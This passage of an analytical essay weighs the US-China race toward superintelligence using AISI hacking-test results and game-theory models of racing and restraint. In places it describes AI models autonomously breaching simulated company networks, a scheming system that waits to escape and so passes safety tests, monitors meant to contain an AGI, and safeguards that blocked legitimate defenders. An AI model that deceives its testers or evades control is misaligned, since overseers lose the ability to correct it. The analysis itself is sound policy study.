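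Amodei takes the danger seriously too. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest threat, democracies with advanced AI second, and AI companies like his own lower. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which can attack the body it protects. He wants them to use AI for defense in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries, and he rejects domestic mass surveillance and propaganda outright. The Decoder reports that critics point to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The contract is consistent with his view that democracies need AI for defense, but it gives his company a financial interest in that view.

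Katzke and Futerman go too far when they call it unlikely that liberal democracy would survive an American victory. They show how its checks and balances could fail, but not how likely that is. The US stayed a democracy while it was the only nuclear power, from 1945 to 1949. That is only mildly reassuring, because a president can't use atomic bombs to watch citizens or arrest opponents, but might be able to use a superintelligence for both.

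A judge can include the danger by estimating the chance that each owner uses a controlled superintelligence well. Let gA and gB be those chances, and suppose that good use is worth 1 and lasting tyranny is worth T under either owner. Then

VA − VB = (gA − gB) · (1 − T)

If T is 0.2, gA is 70% and gB is 20%, the gap is 0.4.

### Comparing our best with their worst

The most common mistake in this step is to compare one's own country at its best with the rival at its worst. This amounts to setting gA at 100% and gB at 0%, which doubles the gap in the last example to 0.8. Aschenbrenner comes close to this mistake when he hopes that Americans can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers" but expects a Chinese victory to threaten the free world's survival. One can spot the mistake by asking the speaker how their own side might misuse a superintelligence, how the rival might use one well, and how likely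 each is.

Critics of the race make the opposite mistake when they argue that the owner makes no difference because an American coup is possible. An American president who wanted to become a dictator would have to get past courts, elections and a free press, while China's leader already rules without a free press or competitive national elections. Amodei admits that such safeguards are eroding in some democracies. Even if gA has fallen to 50% and gB is 20%, though, the gap is still 0.24. Katzke and Futerman themselves agree that a world dominated by the US would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, provided the US stayed a liberal democracy.

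A Chinese official can make the same mistake by trusting his own government to use a superintelligence for order and prosperity while judging the US by its plan for "robust military superiority". He has reason to take that plan seriously, because the Soviet Union lost the Cold War and ceased to exist in 1991.

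## Weighing the advantages and misuse that come before superintelligence

The suicide race argument is about what happens once somebody builds a superintelligence. An obvious objection is that it matters who is ahead before then, whatever the chance of controlling a superintelligence. Existing AI systems mostly do what people tell them, and whoever has the best ones is better able to spy, defend its own networks and perhaps fight. A country that fell behind in 2026 could suffer for it in 2027, even if nobody built a superintelligence until 2050.

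### Breaking into networks

The best evidence for the objection comes from hacking. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into on its own. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network and would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research and, unlike the earlier range, has no deliberately planted way in.

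AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the cyber range on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* gives their records as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12. The models were given only the goal of recovering an administrator's password data from the research part of the network, and they invented techniques and built tools to reach it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

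The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network for intruders. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, or evade a capable security team. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling" in remarks quoted by The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). So someone with unrestricted access to these models could probably break into some ordinary companies for a few hundred dollars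 each.

Sol's failure matters as much to the objection as Astra's success. AISI was already testing Sol in July and OpenAI launched Astra in September, so it took a few months to go from a model that always failed to one that always succeeded. OpenAI itself had rated Astra Critical for hacking, the highest level in its safety framework, which none of its earlier models had reached.

Such jumps may become common. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, measures how long a hacking task can be, in hours of human expert work, for the best models to still complete it 80% of the time. In February, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. The next two models it tested exceeded even the 4.7-month trend. The figure is uncertain because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or longer.

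Hackers are already using AI. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, though "AI-assisted" can mean anything from a better phishing email to an attack like the one on Zero Energy.

### Pathogens and armies

In biology, the main worry is that AI could help untrained people make something dangerous. The UK's AISI found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable plan for recreating a virus from scratch, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

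Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out. In a randomized trial published in 2026, 153 novices attempted laboratory work, some with AI and some with only the internet, and there was no significant difference between the groups on the main measure. This is somewhat reassuring, but a trial with about 75 people in each group can easily miss a modest effect, especially if few people in either group succeed. The novices also used models from mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence of what people could do with models from late 2026.

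A lead in biology doesn't give a government much of a weapon, because a pandemic would probably reach its own people too. The danger comes mostly from misuse by small groups, who will use whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards. A reader of *The Hopium Wars* who had worked on testing AI for biological risks thought a dangerous biology assistant would take far less computing power to train than a frontier model. If so, a careful company can win the race and still not prevent this kind of misuse.

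Military use gives a government a stronger reason to want a lead. A model that can get into a company's research network might also get into an enemy's supply system or power grid, and the same skill helps a defender find weaknesses in its own systems before an attacker does. This falls well short of a decisive advantage, since the enemy keeps its nuclear weapons and can disconnect some of its networks. An army also has to build a new model into its equipment and train people to use it. If that takes two years and the lead is six months, the rival will have an equally good model before the army is ready. The country that adopts AI faster may therefore gain more than the one that invents it first.

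### How long a lead lasts

A lead is worth less if others can quickly match it. They can use the leader's model over the internet, train their own model on its answers (distillation), steal its weights, or wait for somebody to publish an equally good model.

The leader can restrict who uses its model. Axios reported that OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities. These restrictions help, but people can lie about who they are and what they want. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in an espionage campaign, so China's spies were benefiting from an American lead.

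The rules can also stop defenders. When Hugging Face sought help from closed American models during a cyberattack, their safeguards blocked its requests. It instead used GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, as @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports.

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so the lag between the best closed models and open-weight models roughly measures how long the leader keeps an ability to itself. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured the lag on a general index by counting the days since a public closed model had first reached the same score. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*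 gives two more estimates, from Mozilla and the research group Epoch AI.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, July 2026 | Best open models with closed ones, at hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open models with closed ones, in general | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese) with closed ones | 3 months |
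| Raschka, December 2026 | Best American open model (Amazon Ergo) with closed ones | 6 months |

These figures probably understate how far ahead the leading companies are, because those companies may have stronger unreleased models. The lag also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring the gap with a single set of benchmarks, since each benchmark suits the models of a particular period. A test on which the best models already score near the maximum can't show how much better they have become.

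Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of test matters. It completed The Last Ones in July, only three months after the first closed model did. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it succeeded in one attempt out of ten, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. (CAISI is AISI's American counterpart.) On a test of turning known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the hacker run any code on the target, while the best models achieved it for about half of the flaws.

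The gap could widen. Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, according to Tom's Hardware, because the US has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries and American companies have become better at blocking distillation. Theft would narrow the gap, because a thief who copied the weights would immediately have the leader's model. The thief could also remove its safeguards, but would still need enough chips to run it. Zero Energy makes theft easier to imagine, because an AI company also has secret research on its network.

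If hacking ability keeps doubling every 4.7 months, a lead of 4 to 7 months means the leader's models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the followers' models can. Such a lead can be valuable for a while, but it is more useful to defenders than it sounds, because they can use the best models to repair their systems before attackers have anything similar. Fakti.bg reports that AISI thinks open-weight models might match the Zero Energy result in 2027. A government that is ahead in December 2026 but doesn't use its lead may gain very little from it.

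### Leading without finishing

A supporter of the suicide race argument can accept all of this. The advantages come from systems that people can at least mostly control, so they justify leading in controllable systems but not building an uncontrollable one. A country could use AI to protect its networks, develop medicines and equip its army, and still stop before building superintelligence.

Tegmark proposes this in *The Hopium Wars*. He defines "tool AI" as controllable AI that helps us accomplish specific goals, and wants countries to go "full steam ahead" with any tool that meets national safety standards. He thinks tool AI can provide almost everything people now want from AI, including better medicine, safer roads and cheaper goods. He also counts today's military AI as a tool, since commanders don't want to lose control of their weapons. He does, however, support a treaty on lethal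 autonomous weapons.

The standards would be quantitative, as they are in other dangerous industries. By his figures, a jet engine must have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing per hour, and a nuclear reactor less than a 0.0001% chance of a meltdown per year. An AI company would have to show that the chance of losing control was similarly low before releasing AGI. Because an uncontrollable system could escape before release, the standards would also cover development, as they do for research that could cause a pandemic. Companies that wanted to sell AGI would then have a financial reason to work out how to control it.

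Several readers objected to the definition of tool AI. One wrote that if tool AI is defined as AI that we can control, the proposal assumes what it has to show. It is easy to show that people can control AlphaFold, which only predicts the shapes of proteins, but harder to show that they can control a general assistant that manages someone's daily work. Another thought the proposal amounted to "build AI safely" and didn't give enough detail to act on.

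Tegmark replied that his rule puts the burden of proof on the company, so an AI without a quantitative guarantee would stay off the market. This answers the objection to the rule, because a law can require a proof of safety without assuming that anyone will find one, just as drug laws do. But it doesn't answer the objection to his claim that tool AI can give us almost everything we want, because that claim depends on which systems would pass.

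One reader asked whether the West should abandon the whole line of technology behind o1, then OpenAI's newest model, if nobody could give a guarantee for it. The question is harder now because the models that solved Zero Energy came later in the same line. If those models fail the standard, a country that adopts it gives up the lead that made the objection persuasive. The standard can only admit them if it is loose enough to allow models that nobody fully understands.

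If a system runs for a number of hours without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate per hour is below about 3 divided by that number. To meet a strict standard, such as a rate below 0.0001% (one in a million), a developer would need about three million hours without a failure. A thousand copies running at once could accumulate those hours in about four months. But this works only for failures that are as likely in the test as in use, so a schemer that waits until it can escape would pass.

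So a standard for very capable systems would need some understanding of why the system is safe, as well as a count of its failures. Another reader doubted that AI has measurable tolerances like a machine's, and said that scoring its trustworthiness would be like giving your uncle an honesty coefficient. A more optimistic reader suggested monitors that would read the model's memory and check every program it wrote. He thought that this would contain an AGI, but probably not a superintelligence. His view fits the proposal well because it suggests where the line between the two races might fall.

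### Can people keep the two races apart?

People can use a controllable tool to build something uncontrollable. As one reader put it, "A benign superassistant is one query away from outputting world-ending code." Tegmark answered that sensible standards would ban unrestricted assistants of that kind and allow more limited ones.

In 2024 that was mostly a question about the future. By late 2026, METR had found that AI was helping Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. It is difficult to remove an AI's ability to do AI research while keeping its other abilities. To break into Zero Energy, the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and repaired their own tools, which AI researchers also do. A country that tries to build the best AI hacker will probably also get an AI that is good at AI research.

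A lead in controllable systems therefore lowers p if the leader's models speed up capability research more than safety research.

A developer can still let hospitals and security teams use a new model while keeping it away from the work on its successor. The wait that Amodei recommends would do this for 60 to 90 days. A company can also put off a very large training run. OpenAI said in September that it had held back a more powerful model than the one it launched, so selling a strong system doesn't force a company to release the next one.

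The separation is harder to maintain across a whole industry. A customer could use a purchased model for its own AI research, and nobody can restrict what people do with open weights. The reader who had tested AI for biological risks also expected hardware and methods to keep improving even if the world halted large training runs. He thought that within about ten years, small data centers and then home computers would be powerful enough for a self-improving AI, so governments would have to police ever smaller machines. If he is right, stopping short of superintelligence could work for some years, but a permanent stop would require much more surveillance than most people would accept. Those years would still be useful if researchers used them to work on controlling AI.

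### Counting the same advantage twice

People often count an advantage from today's systems as a benefit of reaching superintelligence first. Let W be the value to country A of the controllable systems it has, and let N be the value of a world in which nobody builds a superintelligence. Then A's two options are worth

building a superintelligence: W + pA·VA

stopping at controllable systems: W + N

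W appears in both options, so it can't be a reason to prefer one of them. Suppose pA·VA is 0.5, N is 0.6 and W is 0.15. Someone who adds W only to the option of building gets 0.65 against 0.6 and concludes that A should build. Adding W to both options gives 0.65 against 0.75, so A should stop.

Stopping might reduce W, however, because A would miss out on the systems it could have built later, and a rival that went on might overtake it. In this example stopping is still better unless it costs A more than 0.10, or two-thirds of W. (If the rival went all the way to superintelligence, N would no longer be the right value for the second option.)

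Ted Cruz's warning that shutting down the American AI industry would leave the country without the tools to defend itself is about W, and it is a good argument against a shutdown. One such tool would be a model that finds security holes in American networks before foreign hackers do, but building one doesn't require a superintelligence. A listener can check for the mistake by asking which system would provide the benefit and whether the country could have that system without building a more powerful one.

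Opponents of the race must also account for W. The ban Sanders and Casar proposed covers any system that can match people across a broad range of tasks, and developers might be able to control some of these systems. The ban's supporters should say which useful systems the country would lose, and how it would defend itself against a rival that kept them.

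## Modelling how racing changes the odds

Most of the calculations so far treated p, a developer's chance of keeping control, as fixed. But a developer that fears losing can save time by testing less or by cutting a pause short, and its rivals may then do the same to keep up. A race could therefore make a superintelligence uncontrollable even though a developer working alone and without hurry could have controlled it.

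Nobody can measure this effect directly, so researchers study it with game theory, in which each player chooses what serves it best given what the others do. They can use a model to work out which facts would make the damage large or small, and which assumptions produce a given conclusion, but not to predict how much testing OpenAI would skip to beat Google.

### What teams give up to win

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability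 1 − s.

For example, a team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.4 scores 0.3. It beats a more skilled and more careful team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.8, which scores 0.1. The chance of disaster is then 60% instead of 20%.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward that team. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Here s corresponds to p, and e is the gap between VA and VB when VA is 1.

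When two teams are equally safe, the earlier formula therefore makes the winner's identity worth s · e to each of them.

Now suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s · e. But with n equal teams it had a chance of 1/n of winning anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk for nothing. Cutting safety pays as long as s · e/µ is greater than 1/n, so the teams stop at

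s = µ / (e · n)

or take every precaution if the formula gives more than 1. No team can then do better by changing only its own safety level. Game theorists call such a situation a Nash equilibrium. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ at 1, each chooses a safety level of 50%, although either would have taken every precaution if it had been alone.

Multiplying both sides by e gives s · e = µ/n. The left side is what the winner's identity is worth, and the right side doesn't contain enmity. If the two teams' enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, their safety level falls from 100% to 50%, and the winner's identity is worth 0.5 in both cases. A team that fears its rival more has no more to gain from winning, because the race makes it less likely that anyone wins safely.

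The chance of disaster also depends on how many teams there are and what they know. The table shows this chance for µ = 1, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
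| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and more teams usually do. The exception is when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, raising the number of teams from two to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

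Information makes things worse because it lets teams work out when to gamble. A team that knows it is weak can compensate by skipping precautions. When everyone knows everything, the leader has to consider what the runner-up might do. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and has a safety level of s. The runner-up can overtake by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s · (1 − e), where e is enmity. The leader can therefore raise its safety level only to Δ/e before the runner-up does better by overtaking. With a lead of 0.2, that limit is 20% at an enmity of 1 and 40% at an enmity of 0.5. This qualifies Amodei's plan to use a lead for safety, since the same lead allows less safety the more the runner-up hates to lose.

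The model has two limits that matter for the suicide race argument. It assumes that somebody always builds the AI, so we can't use it to judge whether stopping would be better. It also assumes that a team that takes every precaution is perfectly safe, which Tegmark would deny.

We can relax that last assumption by letting full precautions work only with probability m, the chance that anybody has a working method of control. The winner then keeps control with probability m · s. Both the gain and the loss from cutting safety shrink in proportion to m, so the teams choose the same s as before. With two teams and an enmity of 1, racing halves p whatever m is. It lowers p from 80% to 40% if m is 80%, but only from 10% to 5% if m is 10%. Racing therefore lowers the odds most when control was likely to be possible, so someone who thinks control was nearly hopeless anyway can't also claim that the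 race ruins our chances.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

To ask whether anyone should stop, we need a model in which stopping is possible. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that people who say "if we don't build it, they will" usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. The post quotes an advocate of racing who writes, "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did.

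Katzke and Futerman think countries considering a superintelligence are in a trust dilemma instead. Each prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. They illustrate this with invented payoffs, shown here for one of the two countries.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

(In the paper's printed table, the 2 and the 0 are the other way round if one reads the row player's payoff first. Holding back would then be better whatever the other country did, and there would be no dilemma. The payoffs above are the ones that the paper's text requires.)

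A trust dilemma has two Nash equilibria, one in which both countries hold back and one in which both race. A country's better choice depends on q, the probability it assigns to the other holding back. Holding back is worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + 1 · (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better if q is greater than 1/9, so even a government that is 85% sure its rival will race should hold back.

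That sounds hopeful, but it follows from the invented numbers. If a lone racer got 9 instead of 2, a country would hold back only if it thought the other was at least 50% likely to do the same. At 9.9, the threshold would be 91%. Above 10, no amount of trust would be enough, because the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. So the result depends on whether a country would rather race alone or live in a world where nobody races.

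Katzke and Futerman think that a non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval at home is enough to make a country prefer that nobody races. They are right about a state that cares above all about survival, because such a state gains little from ruling the world if it was already safe.

But a state may want more than safety. A government that shares Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991" could accept a small risk of losing control to get there. Such a government faces a prisoner's dilemma as long as it thinks the risk is small. The two sides may also be playing different games. One country might hold back if it trusted its rival, while the rival would race regardless.

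In a trust dilemma, each side wants to keep its promise as long as it expects the other to do the same, so diplomacy needs to build each side's confidence in the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would gain by cheating even when the other keeps its promise, so an agreement also needs penalties.

### Why near-equal rivals race

Roussel and colleagues try to work out which game countries are in instead of assuming one. Their paper, a May 2026 preprint, hasn't been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their formulas are in the appendix, though, so anyone can check them.

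Two states each choose to pause or to race. Four quantities determine what they should do:

- Δ, the capability gap, is how far the front-runner is ahead.
- W, the winner's advantage, is what a state loses if its rival wins safely. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W.
- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, so that outcome is worth −C.
- σ is the technological uncertainty, which determines how often the state that is behind wins anyway.

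A state that pauses takes full precautions and runs no risk of catastrophe if it wins. A state that races gains a head start but has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins.

These quantities determine which of four "worlds" the states are in. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Preemption, both race, even if they know it may end in ruin. In Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in Katzke and Futerman's dilemma. In Subversion, the front-runner pauses while the laggard races, because the laggard can hope to win only by taking risks that the front-runner doesn't need to take.

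When two states are exactly equal, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, racing while the other pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. According to the formulas, each state will pause alongside a pausing rival only if C is above 1.6, and will pause against a racing rival only if C is above 8.9. So the states are in Preemption when C is below 1.6, in Trust when it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony when it is above 8.9.

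If one of them has a lead of 0.3, twice the head start gained by racing, then racing against a pausing rival would raise its chance of winning only from 95% to 99%, for the same 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. The leader therefore pauses whatever the value of C, while its rival still races until C reaches about 3.9. Equal rivals are the most likely to race each other because speed changes the outcome most when the race is close. The fully informed teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model behave similarly, since a team with a tiny lead can take hardly any safety precautions without losing it.

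The cost C in Roussel and colleagues' model mostly relabels the older model's scale, although they present it as an addition because it can exceed the value of winning. If we set catastrophe at 0 and a safe win at 1, the gap between winning and losing safely becomes W/(1 + C), which is the older model's enmity, and the thresholds depend on W and C only through that ratio. For equal rivals with σ at 0.1, Preemption occurs when enmity is above about 0.39 and Safe Harmony when it is below about 0.10. Someone who values A's rule at 1 and B's at 0.2 has an enmity of 0.8, well inside Preemption, but valuing B's rule at 0.7 would lower it to 0.3, which is in Trust.

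The paper does add a choice between two fixed policies, which is closer to how governments decide than a sliding scale of safety. But its "pause" is an odd kind of moratorium, because somebody always wins in the model. Even if both states pause, one of them ends up with a perfectly safe superintelligence. The model leaves out how a state would value a world in which nobody builds one. Like the older model, it also assumes that enough caution makes control certain.

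### When racing means almost certain ruin

A 15% risk is too low to make this a suicide race, but we can use the appendix to raise the risk and see whether the players stop. The table does this for two equal states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, and shows how high C must be before a state pauses.

| Risk if a racer wins | C needed if the rival pauses | C needed if the rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
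| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 73 |
| 90% | 0 | 449 |
| 99% | 0 | 100 |
| 99.99% | 0 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

If racing is certain to end in ruin, each state pauses, no matter what the other does. Neither has to trust the other, because a state that races has nothing to gain. Tegmark expects governments to behave this way once they understand the danger.

When catastrophe is almost but not quite certain, though, a state becomes much less willing to pause while its rival races. If the risk is 90%, a state that pauses has almost no chance of winning, and its rival will probably ruin everyone anyway. Racing gives it half of the 10% chance that somebody wins safely. Pausing would hardly lower the danger, so it is unattractive however bad the catastrophe would be.

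The exact figures shouldn't be taken seriously. In this model a more reckless racer also gets a bigger head start, and with σ at 0.2 the 449 falls to about 4. But the left column is less sensitive and supports Katzke and Futerman. Once the risk is around 50% or more, neither of two equal rivals wants to race if the other pauses. So over a wide range of costs, a nearly suicidal race is a trust dilemma, where each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

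### Does a worse disaster deter anyone?

Many people expect that if the disaster is bad enough, nobody will dare to risk it. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they are wrong about a race that is already under way. Two players are deciding whether to deploy an AGI worth V. Deployment costs I and succeeds with probability π, and failure costs every player D. If the winner takes everything, the player who deploys first expects

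π · V − (1 − π) · D − I

and the player who lets the other deploy expects

−(1 − π) · D

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I/π, no matter how large D is.

Suppose π is 50%, I is 1, V is 50 and D is 100. Deploying first is worth 25 − 50 − 1 = −26, but coming second is worth −50, so the player deploys. If D rises to 1,000, the payoffs fall to −476 and −500, and the player still deploys. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". It grows with D, because a worse disaster gives more deployments a negative expected value without deterring any of them.

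The cancellation depends on assuming that if one player doesn't deploy, the other certainly will, with the same chance of disaster. If neither deployed, both would get 0, and D would count in full. Tan explains that this is why the result differs from that of Abraham, Kavner and Moon in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They model the choice before the race begins, and find that restraint can be stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise suggests that adding the risks of catastrophe to the game could create conditions for cooperation. The prospect of a bad enough disaster can therefore keep two countries from starting a race, but it can't stop a country that is already racing and is sure its rival will continue.

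Even in Tan's model, a true suicide race deters the players. The threshold I/π grows without limit as π, the chance of success, falls toward zero. With I at 1, the AGI has to be worth 2 if the chance of success is 50%, 100 if it is 1%, and 10,000 if it is 0.01%. The players hold back because they have little chance of getting the prize. An official who wants to discourage racers would therefore do better to argue that they wouldn't keep control than to describe how horrible the failure would be.

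The size of the disaster, D, matters again when the players differ in skill. If a player thinks its own chance of success is πself and its rival's is πrival, deploying first is worth an extra D · (πself − πrival), which Tan calls the "saviour premium". If D is 100 and the chances differ by ten percentage points, the premium is 10, and the player would deploy even if the AGI itself were worth nothing.

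A careful laboratory makes this argument when it races to protect the world from careless ones, and the argument is sound if the laboratory is right about the difference between them. But both players may believe they are the more careful one, and they can't both be right. If they both do believe it, they will race harder the more they fear a disaster. If one player is less skilled and knows it, its premium is negative, and it has a reason to let the other go first.

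Tan proposes reducing the advantage of being first by giving the player who comes second a share S of the AGI's value. This raises the threshold for deploying to I/((1 − 2S) · π), so a share of 40% makes it five times as high. In the example with D at 100, the suicide region disappears only when the share reaches about 49.5%, which means the players would have to split the value almost equally. Tan also proposes making the developer pay for the damage. This may deter the developer beforehand, even though no court could collect after an extinction.

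### Can the leader slow down alone?

In Tan's model, a player who waits can't make anybody safer. The result changes if the danger depends on how fast the leader goes. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time and respond to what the other does. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds what that research can handle, both firms face a constant risk of a disaster that ends their profits.

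The outcome depends on how that danger compares with the profits from going faster. Suppose a firm developing at full speed raises its own profits at a rate of 40% a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 20%, and safety research advances at half that speed. If the danger beyond the safe limit is constant, the formulas give three cases:

- Below about 10% a year, the firms can't sustain a safe pace.
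- Between about 10% and 20% a year, the firms may either race or keep to the safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above about 20% a year, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, and keeping to the safe pace is.

In the middle case, both firms would earn more if they both slowed down, but neither can bring that about alone. If the leader slows down while its rival keeps racing, it gives up its lead and gets only a short period of safety, which lasts because the rival can't create the danger until it has caught up. Once the danger is high enough, that short period is worth giving up the lead for, even if the rival never slows down.

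These firms care only about profits, and they would be more willing to hold back if they also cared about the people who would die. But when safety research is already far behind, the leader races on even in the equilibrium that supports pacing, because waiting for the research to catch up would cost it too much profit. An agreement to pace development therefore works best if it starts before the gap has grown large. Faster safety research also helps, but in a version of the model in which the danger rises steadily with the gap, a race remains possible however fast the research is.

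Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion about information than Armstrong and colleagues. A firm that can hide its internal models for a while can build up a lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. In the example above, suppose the firms discount future profits at 25% a year. If the danger is 15% a year, they can sustain a safe pace as long as each learns about the other's models within about four years. If the danger is 11%, they need to learn within about eight months.

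The two models are about different kinds of knowledge. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level only once, so they can use information about a rival's capability only to decide how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond when they see a rival speed up, and the threat of a response deters each firm from speeding up. Letting rivals verify that a company is keeping to an agreed pace may therefore help, while publishing an exact ranking of who is ahead could make a close race worse.

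### Choosing the game first

The common mistake is to declare which game the countries are playing and then derive the answer from it. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, each side should race, and if it is a trust dilemma, each should hold back when it trusts the other enough. Naming the game therefore assumes the conclusion, even though it seems only to describe the situation.

The same values can produce very different games. Suppose A values a superintelligence it controls at 1, one that B controls at 0.2, and a world without superintelligence at 0.6, and suppose B's values mirror A's. If both race, each is equally likely to win. Only the chance that the winner keeps control varies in the table.

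| p if one races | p if both race | A's best choice if B holds back | A's best choice if B races | Game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 30% | Race (0.70 against 0.60) | Race (0.18 against 0.14) | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50% | 20% | Hold back (0.60 against 0.50) | Race (0.12 against 0.10) | Trust dilemma |
| 50% | 10% | Hold back (0.60 against 0.50) | Hold back (0.10 against 0.06) | Restraint either way |
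| 70% | 20% | Race (0.70 against 0.60) | Hold back (0.14 against 0.12) | Chicken |

(In chicken, each driver wants to keep going only if the other swerves.)

With these values, A should join a race that B has started only if p stays above a third of what it would be if B worked alone. If competition would lower p below that, A does better to stay out, even though it values B's success at only 0.2. People who argue from "they'll build it anyway" miss this possibility because they treat p as the same with one racer or two.

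Both sides of the debate make this mistake. Advocates who say there is no pause button rule out mutual restraint without showing that anyone prefers racing to it. Katzke and Futerman rule out the prisoner's dilemma by assuming that a state wants only to survive. A listener can spot the mistake by asking the speaker to rank four outcomes and give reasons: both sides hold back, both race, only ours races, or only theirs does. A speaker who can do this has an argument, and the ranking will show which game the two sides are playing. The reasons should include how much the chance of controlling the AI falls when the second side joins the race.

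## Estimating whether rivals would stop too

A government willing to stop if its rival stops still has to guess what the rival will do. If country A stops but country B continues and loses control of a superintelligence, A's restraint will only have given everyone a little more time.

Let q again be the chance that B holds back, meaning here that B builds no superintelligence for as long as A's halt lasts. B may be unable or unwilling to build one in that time whatever A does, with a chance of u. Otherwise B may agree to stop and keep its word, with a chance of k. Then

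q = u + (1 − u) · k

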